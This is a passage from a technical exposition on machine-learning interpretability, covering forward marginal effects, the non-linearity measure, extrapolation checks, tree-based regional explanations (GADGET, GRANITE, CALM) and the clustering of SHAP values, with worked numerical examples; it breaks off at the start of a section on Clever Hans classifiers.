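NLM = 1 − ∫ (f(t) − g(t))² dt / ∫ (f(t) − m)² dt

where m is the average prediction along the step. The numerator is the squared error of the straight line, and the denominator is the squared error of simply using the average. A value of 1 means that the prediction follows the line exactly.

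For the step from 1 to 2, the prediction is (1 + t)² and the line is 1 + 3t. They differ by t² − t, whose square integrates to 1/30. The average prediction is 7/3, and the squared deviation from it integrates to 34/45. The NLM is therefore 1 − (1/30)/(34/45) ≈ 0.96.

For the step from −1 to 1, the line is flat at 1, while the prediction averages 1/3. The squared errors integrate to 8/15 for the line and 4/45 for the average, so the NLM is 1 − 6 = −5. The formula resembles the R² of an ordinary regression, whose line never fits its own data worse than their average does. The line in the NLM can fit worse than the average because it has to pass through both end points.

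Scholbeck and colleagues use the NLM to judge whether a smaller step would have a proportionally smaller effect. If ten more years of age raise a patient's predicted diabetes risk by 5%, a high NLM supports the guess that five years would raise it by 2.5%. They treat an effect as clearly non-linear if its NLM is 0 or below. They call a range of steps with nearly linear effects a local linear trust region. To find one, they require an NLM of at least 0.9, but they admit that the right threshold is debatable. For f = x² at x = 1, this region runs from a step of −0.67 to one of 2.03.

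A linear estimate can be wrong even when the NLM is high. The step from 1 to 2 has an NLM of 0.96 and an effect of 3, so a linear estimate for half the step is 1.5. The actual change from 1 to 1.5 is 1.25, so the estimate is 20% too high.

A low NLM can also be harmless, because the NLM does not measure how much the prediction changes. A step from −0.01 to 0.01 also has an NLM of −5, although the prediction never moves by more than 0.0001. The analyst should therefore check how much the prediction varies along the step before worrying about a low NLM.

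### Models built from decision trees

Derivative marginal effects, like derivative-based sensitivity measures, work poorly for tree-based models because the slope is zero at almost every data point. Software often approximates the slope by dividing the difference in predictions by a tiny step, such as 0.0000001. For a forest, this nearly always gives zero. In the rare case that a threshold lies inside the step, a jump of only 0.1 in the prediction gives a slope of 1,000,000.

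A forward marginal effect (FME) works if the step is long enough to cross a threshold. Scholbeck and colleagues illustrate this with a tree trained on a quadratic relationship. At x = −2.5 the tree's slope is zero, but a step of 1 crosses a jump, so the FME correctly shows that the prediction falls. If many of the FMEs are exactly zero, the step is probably too short.

The NLM is harder to interpret for such models. If the prediction is constant along the step, the formula gives 0/0. If the prediction jumps once, the NLM is at most 0.67, reached when the jump is in the middle, and is −1.7 when the jump comes after a tenth of the step. A forest with hundreds of trees has many small jumps, so its prediction can come closer to a straight line.

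### Choosing the step

The question usually determines the step. If a doctor advises a patient to lose 5 kg, the step should be −5 kg. Scholbeck and colleagues point out that 1 kg is a more natural unit than 1 g but may still be too little to have a noticeable effect on the body. Without such context, they suggest a step of one unit of the feature as recorded in the data, or a measure of the feature's spread, such as one standard deviation or a percentage of the interquartile range. The analyst can also compute the effects for several steps and compare them.

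A longer step is more likely to move a point outside the training data. In a demonstration, Scholbeck and colleagues drew values of x evenly between −5 and 5, set the outcome to x² plus noise, trained a random forest and computed FMEs with a step of 1. The step moved every point above 4, about a tenth of the data, outside the training range, and the FMEs for these points followed an erratic pattern unlike the rest. A forest gives every x above 5 the same prediction as the largest x values in its training data, which is about 25. The true change from 4.5 to 5.5 is 10, but the forest's prediction can rise by only about 5, so the effect of x seems to shrink when it is actually growing.

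Scholbeck and colleagues recommend checking every point before and after its step, then either shortening the step or leaving out the points that fail. They describe several checks:

- The envelope check requires each feature to stay within its observed range. It is quick but considers one feature at a time, so a house with ten rooms and forty square metres would pass if other houses have ten rooms and others have forty square metres.
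- The convex hull is the smallest region without dents that contains all the training points. It excludes many odd combinations, but it can still contain large empty areas.
- Outlier scores compare a point with its nearest neighbours in the data. Some of them assume that the data form clusters.
- A density test, proposed by Giles Hooker in 2004, compares the density P of the data at a point with the density U of a uniform distribution. The risk of extrapolation is U/(U + P), and a value above 0.5 counts as extrapolation.

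The last check depends on the density P, which is usually unknown, so the analyst trains a classifier to tell the training data from artificial points spread evenly over the feature space. Real data are scarce where the classifier predicts artificial points. This method works less well with many features, because the artificial points then leave most of the space empty.

The threshold of 0.5 is also strict. For a standard normal feature and a uniform distribution from −3 to 3, it flags every value more than 1.32 from the mean, which is 19% of the real data. A model with thousands of training points may predict well for many of the flagged values.

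### Changing several features at once

The definition also covers changes to several features at once. The analyst adds a step to each chosen feature, predicts again and subtracts the original prediction. At the point (1, 1, 1), the earlier example f = x1 + 2·x2 + 3·x1·x3 equals 6. Raising x1 by 1 adds 4, and raising x3 by 1 adds 3. Raising both gives f(2, 1, 2) = 16, an increase of 10. This is 3 more than the sum of the separate increases, and the difference is the interaction between the two steps.

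The result is a single number for any number of features, whereas plots become impractical beyond two. The NLM also extends to several features, but it covers only proportional changes. For the joint step above, the NLM is 0.96, which applies when both features rise by the same fraction of their steps, but not when x1 rises by its full step and x3 by half of its step.

### Switching categories

A categorical feature such as the weather has no slope, so even software that reports slopes for other features reports differences for it. In an example with 74 cars, the statistics software company Stata sets every car's mileage to the mean. It then predicts the probability of a repair rating of 1, first with all cars marked as domestic and then with all marked as foreign. The difference, about −0.046, is an effect at the means.

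Econometricians usually set every data point to a reference category and then switch it to each of the others. Scholbeck and colleagues instead start from each point's actual category and switch the point to a chosen one. Their software package excludes points already in the chosen category from the average effect, because those points don't change and their zero effects would dilute it.

As a result, opposite changes are measured on different data points. In the package's example of daily bike rentals, changing the 21 holidays to ordinary days raises the prediction by 196 on average, while changing the 710 ordinary days to holidays lowers it by 133. With a common reference category, the two numbers would differ only in sign.

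### An analysis of bike rentals

The package is called fmeffects and runs in the statistics language R. Its introduction, by Löwe, Scholbeck and colleagues (2023), in *fmeffects*, analyses 731 days of bike rentals in Washington. They trained a random forest to predict the number of rentals per day from the season, the weather and similar features, and then asked for the effects of several changes. The package applied the envelope check to the first four:

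| Change | Days in the average | AME (rentals per day) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 °C warmer | 683 | 307 |
| Humidity 10 percentage points lower | 730 | 108 |
| Both | 682 | 414 |
| Both, and wind 5 mph slower | 614 | 538 |
| Weather switched to rain | 710 | −803 |

The individual effects of warmer weather vary widely. Their standard deviation is 611, twice the average. The largest effect in the data is for a day when the temperature was 8 °C. The model predicts 2,699 more rentals for that day if it had been 13 °C.

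The separate effects of temperature and humidity add up to 415, almost exactly the effect of both changes together. Löwe and colleagues conclude that the two changes do not interact on average. They could still interact on individual days if those interactions cancel out in the average.

The average NLM for the combined change is 0.36, so a straight line generally describes these effects poorly. But the NLM has no lower limit, so a few very negative values can pull the average down. For example, nine values of 0.9 and one of −5 average only 0.31. Löwe and colleagues count negative values as zero in one of their plots, which gives a different average from the one the package prints.

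An effect measured for one step size may not scale proportionally to another. Raising humidity by one percentage point lowers the prediction by 19.9 rentals on average. Lowering it by ten points raises the prediction by 108 on average, rather than the 199 that a proportional effect would give.

The envelope check removes 7% of the days for the temperature change and 16% for the change in three features, so averages for different changes describe slightly different sets of days. For warmer weather, many of the removed days are likely to be the hottest ones, where another 5 °C would exceed the observed range.

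The effect of rain is the least reliable result. Only 21 of the 731 days were rainy. Every switched day kept its original humidity, which creates rainy days with unusually dry air. Löwe and colleagues warn that switching categories can cause extrapolation, but they did not use the envelope check here. The check would not have helped, because rain and dry air each occur in the data.

### How forward effects relate to ICE and PD

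An FME is the height of a data point's ICE curve at x + h minus its height at x, the point's own value. The AME, however, is not always a difference between two heights on the PD curve. The AME moves every point from its own value, while a difference on the PD curve first sets all points to the same value and then moves them together.

For f = x² and a feature with mean 0, the average marginal effect (AME) of a step of 1 is the average of 2x + 1, which is 1. The partial dependence (PD) curve rises by 1 between x = 0 and x = 1, but by 5 between x = 2 and x = 3. The two methods always agree when the prediction is linear in the feature being changed, even if interactions with other features make the slope differ between data points.

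Correlated features can widen the gap between the AME and the PD curve. If f = x1²·x2, and both features are standard normal with a correlation of 0.9, the PD curve of x1 is flat at 0 because x2 averages 0. The FME for a step of 1 in x1 is (2·x1 + 1)·x2, which averages 1.8 because x1 and x2 usually have the same sign in the data. The AME reflects this correlation because each FME starts from a real combination of feature values, while the PD curve averages over many combinations that rarely occur.

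*Local causal effects with continuous exposures* (2023) draws the same distinction for slopes in a causal setting. It separates the effect of shifting everyone's exposure slightly from its current level and the effect of shifting it after first setting everyone to the same level.

### Comparison with LIME

LIME also explains a single prediction. It samples artificial points, weights them by their distance from the data point being explained, and fits a simple model, usually linear, to the original model's predictions for them. The coefficients describe how the prediction changes near that point. The user has to choose a distance measure, the width of the neighbourhood and how strongly to limit the number of features in the simple model. For a forward effect, the user chooses only the features and their steps.

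The width can even change the sign of the explanation. Scholbeck and colleagues use an example from a textbook by Christoph Molnar in which the true effect near the data point is negative, but LIME shows either no effect or a positive one at widths of 0.75 and 2.

In a simplified version of LIME that gives equal weight to all points within a distance w, the slope of the fitted line depends on w. For f = x³ at x = 0, the slope is 0.6·w², which is 0.6 for a width of 1 and 2.4 for a width of 2, although the true slope is zero. Forward effects from x = 0 also vary with the size of the step, from 1 for a step of 1 to 8 for a step of 2. But a step, such as two years or two kilograms, is part of the user's question, whereas few users could say what width their question calls for.

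LIME's results also vary between runs because it samples points at random. Scholbeck and colleagues cite research in which repeated runs with the same settings gave different explanations of the same prediction. An FME is always the same for a given model, data point and step.

This comparison favours FMEs partly because they have a narrower task. LIME describes all features at once and can pick out the few that matter, while the user of an FME must already know which change to study. LIME also averages over a neighbourhood, which can smooth out small jumps in a forest's predictions. An FME depends on only two predictions, so one odd jump between them can distort it.

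### Whether to abandon derivatives

The fmeffects user guide on R-universe, a website for R packages, recommends abandoning derivative-based effects in favour of forward ones. It argues that people read slopes as the effect of a one-unit change, which can be badly wrong when the prediction function is curved, and that slopes are useless for tree-based models.

The second reason is decisive for the models it applies to. The first is an objection to one way of interpreting slopes, and it matters less when the change is small, because a slope describes small changes correctly. Many economic questions are about small changes. Rothenhäusler and Yu (2019), in *Incremental Causal Effects*, give the example of how private spending responds to a slight tax increase.

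They also show that such effects are easier to estimate from real-world data. To estimate the effect of a slightly higher tax, one needs comparable people who pay slightly different taxes. For a much higher tax, one needs comparable people whose taxes differ widely, and they may not exist. Rothenhäusler and Yu prove that the effect of a slight shift can be identified in some cases where the effect of a large change cannot. In certain settings with limited data, the estimate for a slight shift is also more precise.

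*Optimally weighted average derivative effects* (2023) adds that a large step may give some people unrealistic values, making the average effect scientifically uninteresting. Shrinking the step to zero avoids this. Forward effects have the same problem in the form of extrapolation, and the usual solution of dropping points changes the population being averaged. The paper's arguments concern effects on real outcomes, which require causal assumptions, but the difficulty of learning about distant values also applies to a trained model.

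Slopes are also convenient. Scholbeck notes that when analysts know the model's equation, they usually calculate marginal effects directly from it. They do not have to choose a step with slopes, so two researchers with the same model and data get the same AME.

Marginal effects are slopes for continuous variables and differences for categorical ones. In *Marginal Effects for Continuous Variables*, a handout for students at the University of Notre Dame, Williams (2021) says that he personally finds the slopes much less useful and harder to interpret than the differences.

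There is therefore no need to abandon slopes altogether. For a logistic regression and a small change, multiplying the slope by the size of the change gives nearly the same result as the forward effect. In the age example, one more year raises the risk of a 60-year-old by 4.98 percentage points, and the slope gives 5. But for a 40-year-old and a change of five years, the slope underestimates the increase by more than a third, so the forward effect is the better choice.

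## Splitting the data where the effects differ

In the example function f = x1 + 2·x2 + 3·x1·x3, the slope in x3 is 3·x1, so positive and negative slopes cancel in the average. A regional explanation avoids this by dividing the data points into groups with similar effects and averaging within each group. Splitting the points at x1 = 0 gives an average slope of about 2.39 where x1 is positive and −2.39 where it is negative. The variance of the slopes falls from 9 over all points to about 3.3 within each group.

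With a trained model, nobody knows the right split in advance, so analysts search for it with a decision tree. Such trees usually predict an outcome, such as a house price. Here the tree predicts the effects:

1. Compute a local effect for every data point. It can be a single number, such as a forward marginal effect, or a whole ICE curve.
2. For every candidate feature and threshold, divide the points into those up to the threshold and those above it.
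3. Measure how much the local effects vary within each of the two groups, and add the two amounts.
4. Keep the split with the smallest sum.
5. Repeat the search inside each group until a stopping rule ends it. Then average the local effects in every final group.

### Conditional average marginal effects

Scholbeck and colleagues apply this procedure to forward marginal effects, so the tree minimises the variation within each group in the effects of a stated step. The average effect in a group is its conditional average marginal effect (cAME). Any regression tree can do the splitting, but Scholbeck and colleagues chose conditional inference trees, which split only where a permutation test shows a statistically significant relation between a feature and the effects. The tree stops growing when no feature passes the test or when a split would make a group smaller than a set minimum.

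They tried this on a standard data set of housing districts in Boston. Adding one room to the average home in a district raises the predicted median home value by $5,430 on average. The effects typically differ from that average by about $3,700 (a standard deviation of 0.68 times the mean). The tree split the districts into four groups. One group contains 113 districts where homes have at most 6.4 rooms on average and at most 11.4% of residents count as "lower status" in the data. In that group, the average effect is $6,790 and the standard deviation is only about $2,100, or 0.31 times the mean.

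A tree can produce a group whose effects vary more than those in the full dataset. In the same data, Scholbeck and colleagues computed the effect of lowering the crime rate by 5 units. These effects were already similar before the split, with a relative spread of 0.32. Two of the three resulting groups had spreads of 0.06 and 0.04, but the third, 30 districts with high crime, had a spread of 0.65. The total variation can fall even when one group contains most of the unusual effects, so an analyst should report each group's spread next to its average.

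### REPID and whole curves

A different step could lead to different groups from those above. *REPID* (Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio, 2022) instead uses ICE curves, which cover the whole range of a feature. It first centres each curve by subtracting the curve's mean. It then adds up the squared distances between each centred curve and the average curve of its group, over all curves and grid values. The tree searches all the other features for the split that makes this sum smallest. It stops when a further split brings no improvement or when it reaches a limit set by the analyst.

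Herbinger and colleagues prove that, after centring, the REPID criterion depends only on interactions with the feature under study. In the example function, the centred curve of x3 is 3·x1·x3, which does not contain x2. Without centring, the curves would also differ in height because of the terms x1 and 2·x2. The tree would still split first at x1 = 0, but its best second split would be at x2 = 0, even though x2 does not interact with any other feature.

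An older method, VINE, works in the opposite order. It clusters ICE curves with similar slopes, then searches for a simple rule to describe each cluster. The rules can overlap, and some clusters have no good rule. Herbinger and colleagues tested VINE on simulated data in which the slope of one feature was −8, 0, 8 or 16, depending on two other features. With two clusters, VINE separated the curves sensibly. When it started with five clusters and merged them into three, two of the three still mixed curves with clearly different slopes. A tree doesn't need a separate step to describe its groups, because the thresholds that produce each group also define it.

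### GADGET and several features

REPID produces a separate set of groups for every feature, so a model with ten features can have ten different partitions of the same data. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) introduced GADGET, which finds one partition for several features. The analyst lists the features to explain and the features on which the tree may split. The splitting criterion is the variation of the local effects, summed over all the features to explain. REPID is the special case of GADGET with ICE curves and a single feature to explain.

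GADGET can also use the small differences that ALE computes in each bin, or the Shapley values of single predictions, as its local effects. Because Shapley values divide each interaction among the features involved, interactions of many features are harder to detect. Herbinger and colleagues tested this with interactions of up to four features. When GADGET computed the Shapley values only once, it went beyond the first split in about 10% of runs with a boosted-tree model. Recomputing them after every split raised this to 87% but required much more computation.

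GADGET stops splitting at a maximum depth, at a minimum group size, or when the next split would remove less than a fraction γ of the variation that the previous split removed. In the example function, the split at x1 = 0 removes 63.7% of the variation in the curves of x3, and the best further split removes another 12.3%. With γ = 0.2, a further split has to remove at least 12.7%, so the tree stops at two groups. With γ = 0.15, the threshold falls to 9.5% and the tree continues to four groups. The number of groups in a GADGET result therefore depends partly on γ, which Herbinger and colleagues set between 0.1 and 0.25 in their own tests.

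In one application, Herbinger and colleagues used data from COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. They trained a model on 3,373 defendants to predict whether a defendant's COMPAS score for violent crime was high or low. On average, the model predicted a slightly higher risk for African-American than for white defendants. GADGET split the defendants by age, at about 32, and then by number of prior crimes, which removed 86% of the variation in the local effects. The differences by ethnicity and gender were larger in two of the four groups, older defendants with many prior crimes and younger ones with few. An audit that relied on the overall average would have understated these differences. The results describe the trained model, and the researchers draw no conclusions about COMPAS itself.

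### Why explanation methods disagree

Two explanation methods often give different answers about the same model. In GRANITE, Herbinger and colleagues trace this to two choices. Methods differ in how much of an interaction they credit to each feature, and in whether they average over the marginal or the conditional distribution. Their example separates the two:

f = 3·x1·x2 + x3 + 2·x4

Here x1 is standard normal, and x2 and x3 are each −1 or 1 with equal probability. x4 is normal with mean x3 and variance 1, so x3 and x4 are dependent. The table shows how much the prediction changes under different explanations, first over all data and then within a region.

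| Change | Explanation | All data | Within a region |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 from 0 to 1 | PD curve | 0 | 3 (where x2 = 1) |
| x1 from 0 to 1 | ICE curve of a point with x2 = 1 | 3 | 3 (where x2 = 1) |
| x4 from 0 to 1 | PD curve | 2 | 2 (where x3 = 1) |
| x4 from 0 to 1 | M-plot | 2.76 | 2 (where x3 = 1) |

The two explanations of x1 disagree only because x1 interacts with x2, since the two features are independent. The explanations of x4 disagree because x3 varies with x4, even though x4 doesn't interact with any other feature. Among points with x4 = 1, x3 averages 0.76, and the M-plot adds this average to the effect of x4. The difference disappears once x3 is fixed.

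GRANITE turns this observation into a splitting criterion. The analyst picks two explanations, and the tree looks for regions where the difference between them, added up over all features, is as small as possible. Comparing ICE with PD curves leads to regions with weak interactions. Comparing M-plots with PD curves leads to regions where the features are nearly independent. The algorithm has these steps:

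1. Combine the value of each feature at every data point with the remaining features of every other point, and store the predictions. For 1,000 points, this takes a million predictions per feature.
2. Try up to 40 thresholds per feature and keep the split that reduces the disagreement most.
3. Repeat until the tree reaches its maximum depth or the groups would have fewer than 20 points.
4. Undo splits that reduce the disagreement too little to justify an additional group.

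Herbinger and colleagues tested GRANITE on hourly bike rentals in Washington. They found the groups in the training data and measured the disagreement on separate test data. The table gives the disagreement that remained for a boosted-tree model, as a percentage of the disagreement without any split:

| Explanations compared | Up to 2 groups | Up to 4 groups | Up to 8 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE and PD curves | 30 | 12 | 4 |
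| Permutation importance and importance of the feature alone | 42 | 16 | 6 |
| M-plots and PD curves | 36 | 16 | 11 |
| Conditional and ordinary permutation importance | 26 | 6 | 3 |

A neural network and a random forest gave similar results. The largest remainder at eight groups was 16%, for M-plots and PD curves of the forest. These are large reductions for such small trees, but the data set has an unusually clear contrast between working days and days off.

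Each run of GRANITE in these tests removed only one cause of disagreement. Removing both causes in the example function above requires splitting on both x2 and x3, which produces four groups. GRANITE does not address disagreement from random variation, such as differences between repeated runs of LIME. Agreement between two methods is also not evidence that the model itself is right.

### Groups that change with the data

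Decision trees are unstable because a small change in the data can change the first split, and every later split depends on it. For the example function, if GADGET explains all three features at once, a split at x3 = 0 reduces the criterion exactly as much as a split at x1 = 0. In a finite sample, the choice between them depends on chance, so two analysts with different samples could report different groups for the same model even though both found the same interaction.

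Correlated features make instability worse. Herbinger and colleagues simulated data in which the slope of x1 was 3 where x3 was positive and −3 elsewhere, so the correct split was on x3. They trained a neural network 30 times at each of several correlations between x1 and x3. Up to a correlation of 0.7, GADGET always split on x3 first. At 0.9, it did so in every run with ALE, in 97% of runs with Shapley values and in only 70% with ICE curves. The network's prediction error was lowest at this correlation, so checking it would not have revealed the problem.

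The ICE curves were wrong because they extrapolated, so the tree grouped the points partly by arbitrary predictions. In her thesis, *On Grouping and Partitioning Approaches in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Herbinger (2023) names interactions and extrapolation as the two usual causes of differing local effects, and each needs a different kind of split. For extrapolation, she splits the data by the uncertainty of the predictions, which yields at least one region with a reliable PD curve. That work concerns the settings of learning algorithms rather than patients or houses.

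Using ALE avoids most of the extrapolation but tends to produce more groups. In the test with interactions of up to four features, the correct number of groups was five. The median was five with ICE curves, but with ALE it was seven for a boosted-tree model and nine for a random forest.

Another remedy is to remove features without real interactions before growing the tree, and Herbinger and colleagues propose a procedure called PINT to do this. PINT shuffles the outcomes, retrains the model and records how much each feature's local effects vary, repeating this 100 times or more. A feature stays only if its effects vary more in the original model than in 95% of the retrained ones. In a simulation where x1 interacted with x2, and x3 closely followed x2, GADGET without PINT also split on x3 and sometimes on an irrelevant fourth feature. With PINT, it split only on x1 and x2.

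PINT needs the true outcomes and many rounds of training, so it doesn't suit a model that the analyst can only query. It can also remove a useful feature. In the bike rental example, it kept only the hour and whether the day was a working day. When Herbinger and colleagues put temperature back by hand, GADGET used it to split the working days further, and the variation in the effects of the hour fell by another 15%.

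Scholbeck and colleagues recommend trees that test each split for significance, which makes arbitrary splits rarer. They also mention trees that divide the data into more than two groups at a time. Fewer splits then depend on earlier ones, but these trees take much more computation. Averaging many trees in a forest would also be more stable, but it would not give a single set of groups to report. Scholbeck and colleagues also advise comparing the groups and ignoring the shape of the tree, since trees with their splits in a different order can define the same groups.

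### Too many groups

Regional explanations work best when an effect changes abruptly, as it does between working days and days off. The interaction 3·x1·x3 changes gradually, so no finite number of groups captures it completely. Each doubling of the number of groups cuts the remaining variance in the slopes of x3 to about a third, from 3.3 with two groups to 1.06 with four and about 0.3 with eight. But the average effects of eight groups are harder to understand than the sentence "the slope is three times x1".

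GRANITE can produce fewer groups if the analyst allows interactions between pairs of features to remain, so that the tree removes only those that involve three or more. Herbinger and colleagues demonstrate this on a function that equals x1 + 0.7·x1·x2 where x3 is at least 0 and −x1 + 0.7·x1·x4 elsewhere. One split at x3 = 0 is enough, and a plot of one pair of features shows the interaction that remains in each region. For the bike rentals, the same approach split the data only by whether the day was a working day and left the joint effect of hour and temperature to be shown in a plot.

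With many features, the number of plots also becomes a problem, because each group needs one plot per feature. In a spam filter with 57 features, Herbinger and colleagues first discarded the 27 whose ICE curves hardly varied and then applied PINT, which left 12. GADGET then divided the e-mails into five groups, which removed 67% of the variation in the effects of these 12 features. The remaining third is variation within the groups, which the average curves don't show.

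### Confidence intervals for groups found by a tree

Scholbeck and colleagues attach a confidence interval to each group's average, using the standard formula

cAME ± t · SD/√n

where SD is the standard deviation of the effects in the group, n is the number of points, and t is about 2 for a 95% interval. For the 30 districts with high crime, the average effect is 0.86 thousand dollars, and the interval runs from 0.65 to 1.07.

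The formula is meant for groups that someone chose before looking at the effects. Here the tree chose the group because its effects differed from the others, so the difference is likely to look larger than it is, and the interval does not account for this. If a tree tries a split on each of 20 independent yes-or-no features that are unrelated to the effects, the probability that at least one difference appears significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Significance tests in the tree can prevent many such splits, but they do not correct the intervals for the splits that remain.

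A simple solution is to find the groups in one half of the data and calculate the averages and intervals in the other half. The GRANITE test on bike rentals separated the data in a similar way. This makes the estimates less precise, since a group of 30 points would leave only about 15 for the interval.

### Models that are additive within regions

Regional explanations approximate an existing model. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) instead builds a model, called a conditionally additive local model (CALM), from regional curves, so the curves describe the model exactly. Only analysts who are free to choose their model can use this approach.

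A CALM builds on the generalized additive model, which adds up one curve per feature and is easy to read but cannot represent interactions. In a CALM, a feature can have several curves, and a small tree on the other features chooses which one applies. For the example function, an ordinary additive model can explain at most 36% of the variance. Giving x3 separate curves for positive and negative x1 raises this to 77%, and giving it four curves raises it to 92%.

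Training takes four steps:

1. Train an accurate model of any kind, by default boosted trees.
2. For each feature whose ICE curves vary at least as much as those of the median feature, grow a tree with the GADGET measure of variation. By default, a tree has at most two levels, and so at most four curves.
3. Add these trees one by one, starting with the most useful, as long as each brings the sum of the curves noticeably closer to the trained model. This removes duplicates, since an interaction between x1 and x3 produces a tree for both features and one is often enough.
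4. Fit all the curves to the real outcomes.

The paper compares CALM with three other kinds of model on 24 data sets, without tuning any of the models for a particular data set. The table shows on how many data sets CALM was at least as accurate, ignoring differences no larger than the variation between test rounds.

| Compared with | Predicting numbers | Predicting classes |
|---|---|---|
| Additive model | 14 of 14 | 10 of 10 |
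| Additive model with surfaces for pairs of features | 6 of 14 | 7 of 10 |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 3 of 14 | 6 of 10 |

Where boosted trees were more accurate than the additive model, CALM closed a median of 37% of the gap when predicting numbers and 31% when predicting classes. With three levels instead of two, these shares rose to 49% and 41%, but readers had to follow roughly twice as many interactions. On average, CALM added about eight curves to the additive model, while the model with surfaces used 14 or 15 surfaces.

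In simulations, CALM explained 99% of the variance in the outcome when the curve of one feature switched according to the signs of two others, compared with 71% for the model with surfaces for pairs of features. When two features interacted gradually, the model with surfaces did slightly better, explaining 97% against CALM's 96%.

A feature's curve can also leave out part of its effect on the prediction. In the model of bike rentals, the curve for the hour adds 246 rentals at 8 am on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off. But between 6 and 7 am, the model also switches to different curves for temperature and year. Moving the hour across this point changes the prediction by another 36 to 334 rentals, which the curve for the hour does not include. The plots mark such points with a dotted line and an arrow showing the direction of the jump.

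The regions were fairly stable when the researchers refitted CALM on five overlapping subsets, each with 80% of the data. For 77% of the 376 features, all five fits agreed on whether to split the feature, and for 71% they agreed on the complete tree. These figures somewhat overstate the stability, because a feature that no fit splits counts as agreement, and the procedure proposes trees for only about half of the features.

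In a user study, 25 people answered questions about how the hour affected predicted rentals. They got 54% right with CALM's curves and 34% right with heatmaps of feature pairs. The study did not balance the order of the two formats or the data sets used with them, so practice or an easier data set could explain part of the difference.

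## Grouping data points by their explanations

The trees in the previous section divide data points by thresholds on their features. Another way to find groups is to explain each prediction and then run an ordinary clustering algorithm on the explanations. Each explanation is a list of numbers, called attributions, that measure how much each feature contributed to the prediction. For example, the algorithm groups two patients together if the same features raised or lowered their predictions by similar amounts, even if their measurements differ.

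### SHAP values

Most analysts use SHAP values as the attributions. These follow the same rule as Shapley effects but divide up a single prediction instead of the variance of all predictions. The analyst fixes the features one at a time at the data point's values. A feature's SHAP value is the change in the average prediction when that feature is fixed, averaged over all orders in which the features can be fixed.

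At the point (1, 1, 1), the example function f = x1 + 2·x2 + 3·x1·x3 equals 6, and its average is 0. If x1 enters before x3, it adds 1 and x3 then adds 3. If x3 enters first, it adds 0 and x1 then adds 4. Averaging over the two orders gives SHAP values of 2.5 for x1 and 1.5 for x3. The SHAP value of x2 is 2, because it adds 2 in every order. The three values sum to 6, the difference between this prediction and the average.

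Three other points all have a prediction of 2:

| Point | x1 | x2 | x3 | SHAP value of x1 | Of x2 | Of x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| R | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Q is closer to P than to R in raw values, but Q and R have identical SHAP values. P's SHAP values differ because its prediction comes from x1 instead of x2.

Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, call this procedure supervised clustering. Its main advantage is that it determines how much each feature should count. With the raw data, the distance between two people depends on whether income is measured in dollars or thousands of dollars, because that changes how much income counts relative to age. SHAP values are all in the units of the prediction, so a difference of 0.5 means the same for every feature,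 and features that barely change the predictions have little influence on the grouping.

The procedure can also find subgroups within one of the model's classes. *SHAP-Based Supervised Clustering for Sample Classification and the Generalized Waterfall Plot* (2025) reports a simulation in which some samples in a class had a positive first feature and a negative second feature, and others had the signs reversed. Clustering the SHAP values separated the two groups.

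### The census example

Lundberg and colleagues trained a boosted-tree model on US census records to predict the log-odds that a person earns at least $50,000 a year. They computed SHAP values for 2,000 people and grouped the people by these values using hierarchical clustering, which starts with one group per person and repeatedly merges the most similar groups. They found distinct subgroups of people whose predictions had similar reasons.

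To score the groupings, they replaced each person's prediction with the group's average and calculated R², the share of the variation in the predictions that the group averages explain. R² is 1 when everybody is in a separate group and 0 when everybody is in one group. A good grouping keeps R² high for as long as possible as the groups merge. SHAP values did better than Saabas values, an older attribution method for decision trees that considers only one order of the features. The advantage was also clear in a second data set, where the task was to predict cognitive scores in Alzheimer's disease from 200 gene-based features.

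This score is a poor measure of whether people in the same group share reasons for their predictions. A person's SHAP values sum to the prediction minus a constant, so people with similar SHAP values have similar predictions. Sorting people by their predictions and cutting the list into groups could score higher, but would put P, Q and R together.

### Scaling, distance and the number of groups

Suppose a model gives the log-odds of a disease as 0.1·(age − 60) + 0.01·(pulse − 70), where 60 and 70 are the average age and pulse. The two terms are then the SHAP values. The table shows how k-means, a common clustering algorithm, divides four patients into two groups:

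| Patient | Age | Pulse | SHAP value of age | SHAP value of pulse | Group by raw values | Group by SHAP values | Group by standardised SHAP values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 80 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 64 | 60 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 56 | 80 | −0.4 | 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 50 | 60 | −1.0 | −0.1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Clustering on the raw values groups the patients by pulse, which barely affects their predictions, while clustering on the SHAP values groups them by age. If the analyst then standardises each column of SHAP values to a standard deviation of 1, pulse again counts as much as age, and clustering produces the first grouping again. In a linear model, standardised SHAP values equal the standardised features, apart from their signs, so the model's coefficients no longer influence the groups.

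Standardising is nevertheless common. *Machine learning-driven decision support for antibiotic optimization in typhoid fever* joined each patient's SHAP values from three models, standardised them and formed five groups with k-means. Standardising stops the model with the largest values from dominating the clustering, but it magnifies the values of features that matter little in all three models. Dividing each model's values by a single number for that model would avoid this.

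The distance measure determines whether the size of the attributions affects the grouping. If one patient has SHAP values of 0.2 and 0.1 and another has 2 and 1, the Euclidean distance between them is large. If the measure compares only the proportions between the values, the distance is zero, even though the first patient's prediction is nearly average and the second's is extreme.

There is no standard way to choose the clustering algorithm and the number of groups. *Prediction of cognitive performance by demographics, sleep, and brain morphometry* compared three algorithms using four numerical criteria and visual inspection, and kept the algorithm and number of groups that gave clearly separated and interpretable groups. This search is reasonable, but it favours groups that look cleaner in this sample than they would in another.

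The choice of data points also limits what the groups can describe. *Explainable SHAP-space fall risk profiling from electronic health records* grouped 3,016 hospital patients who fell and whom the model had flagged. The groups therefore describe the risks that the model detects, and patients whose falls it missed may have quite different risks.

### Accidental cues in image classifiers

In images, the attributions form a heatmap that shows how much each pixel contributed. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, clustered such maps to find out how classifiers recognise objects. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was really reacting to people's body language. Their method, spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), has four steps:

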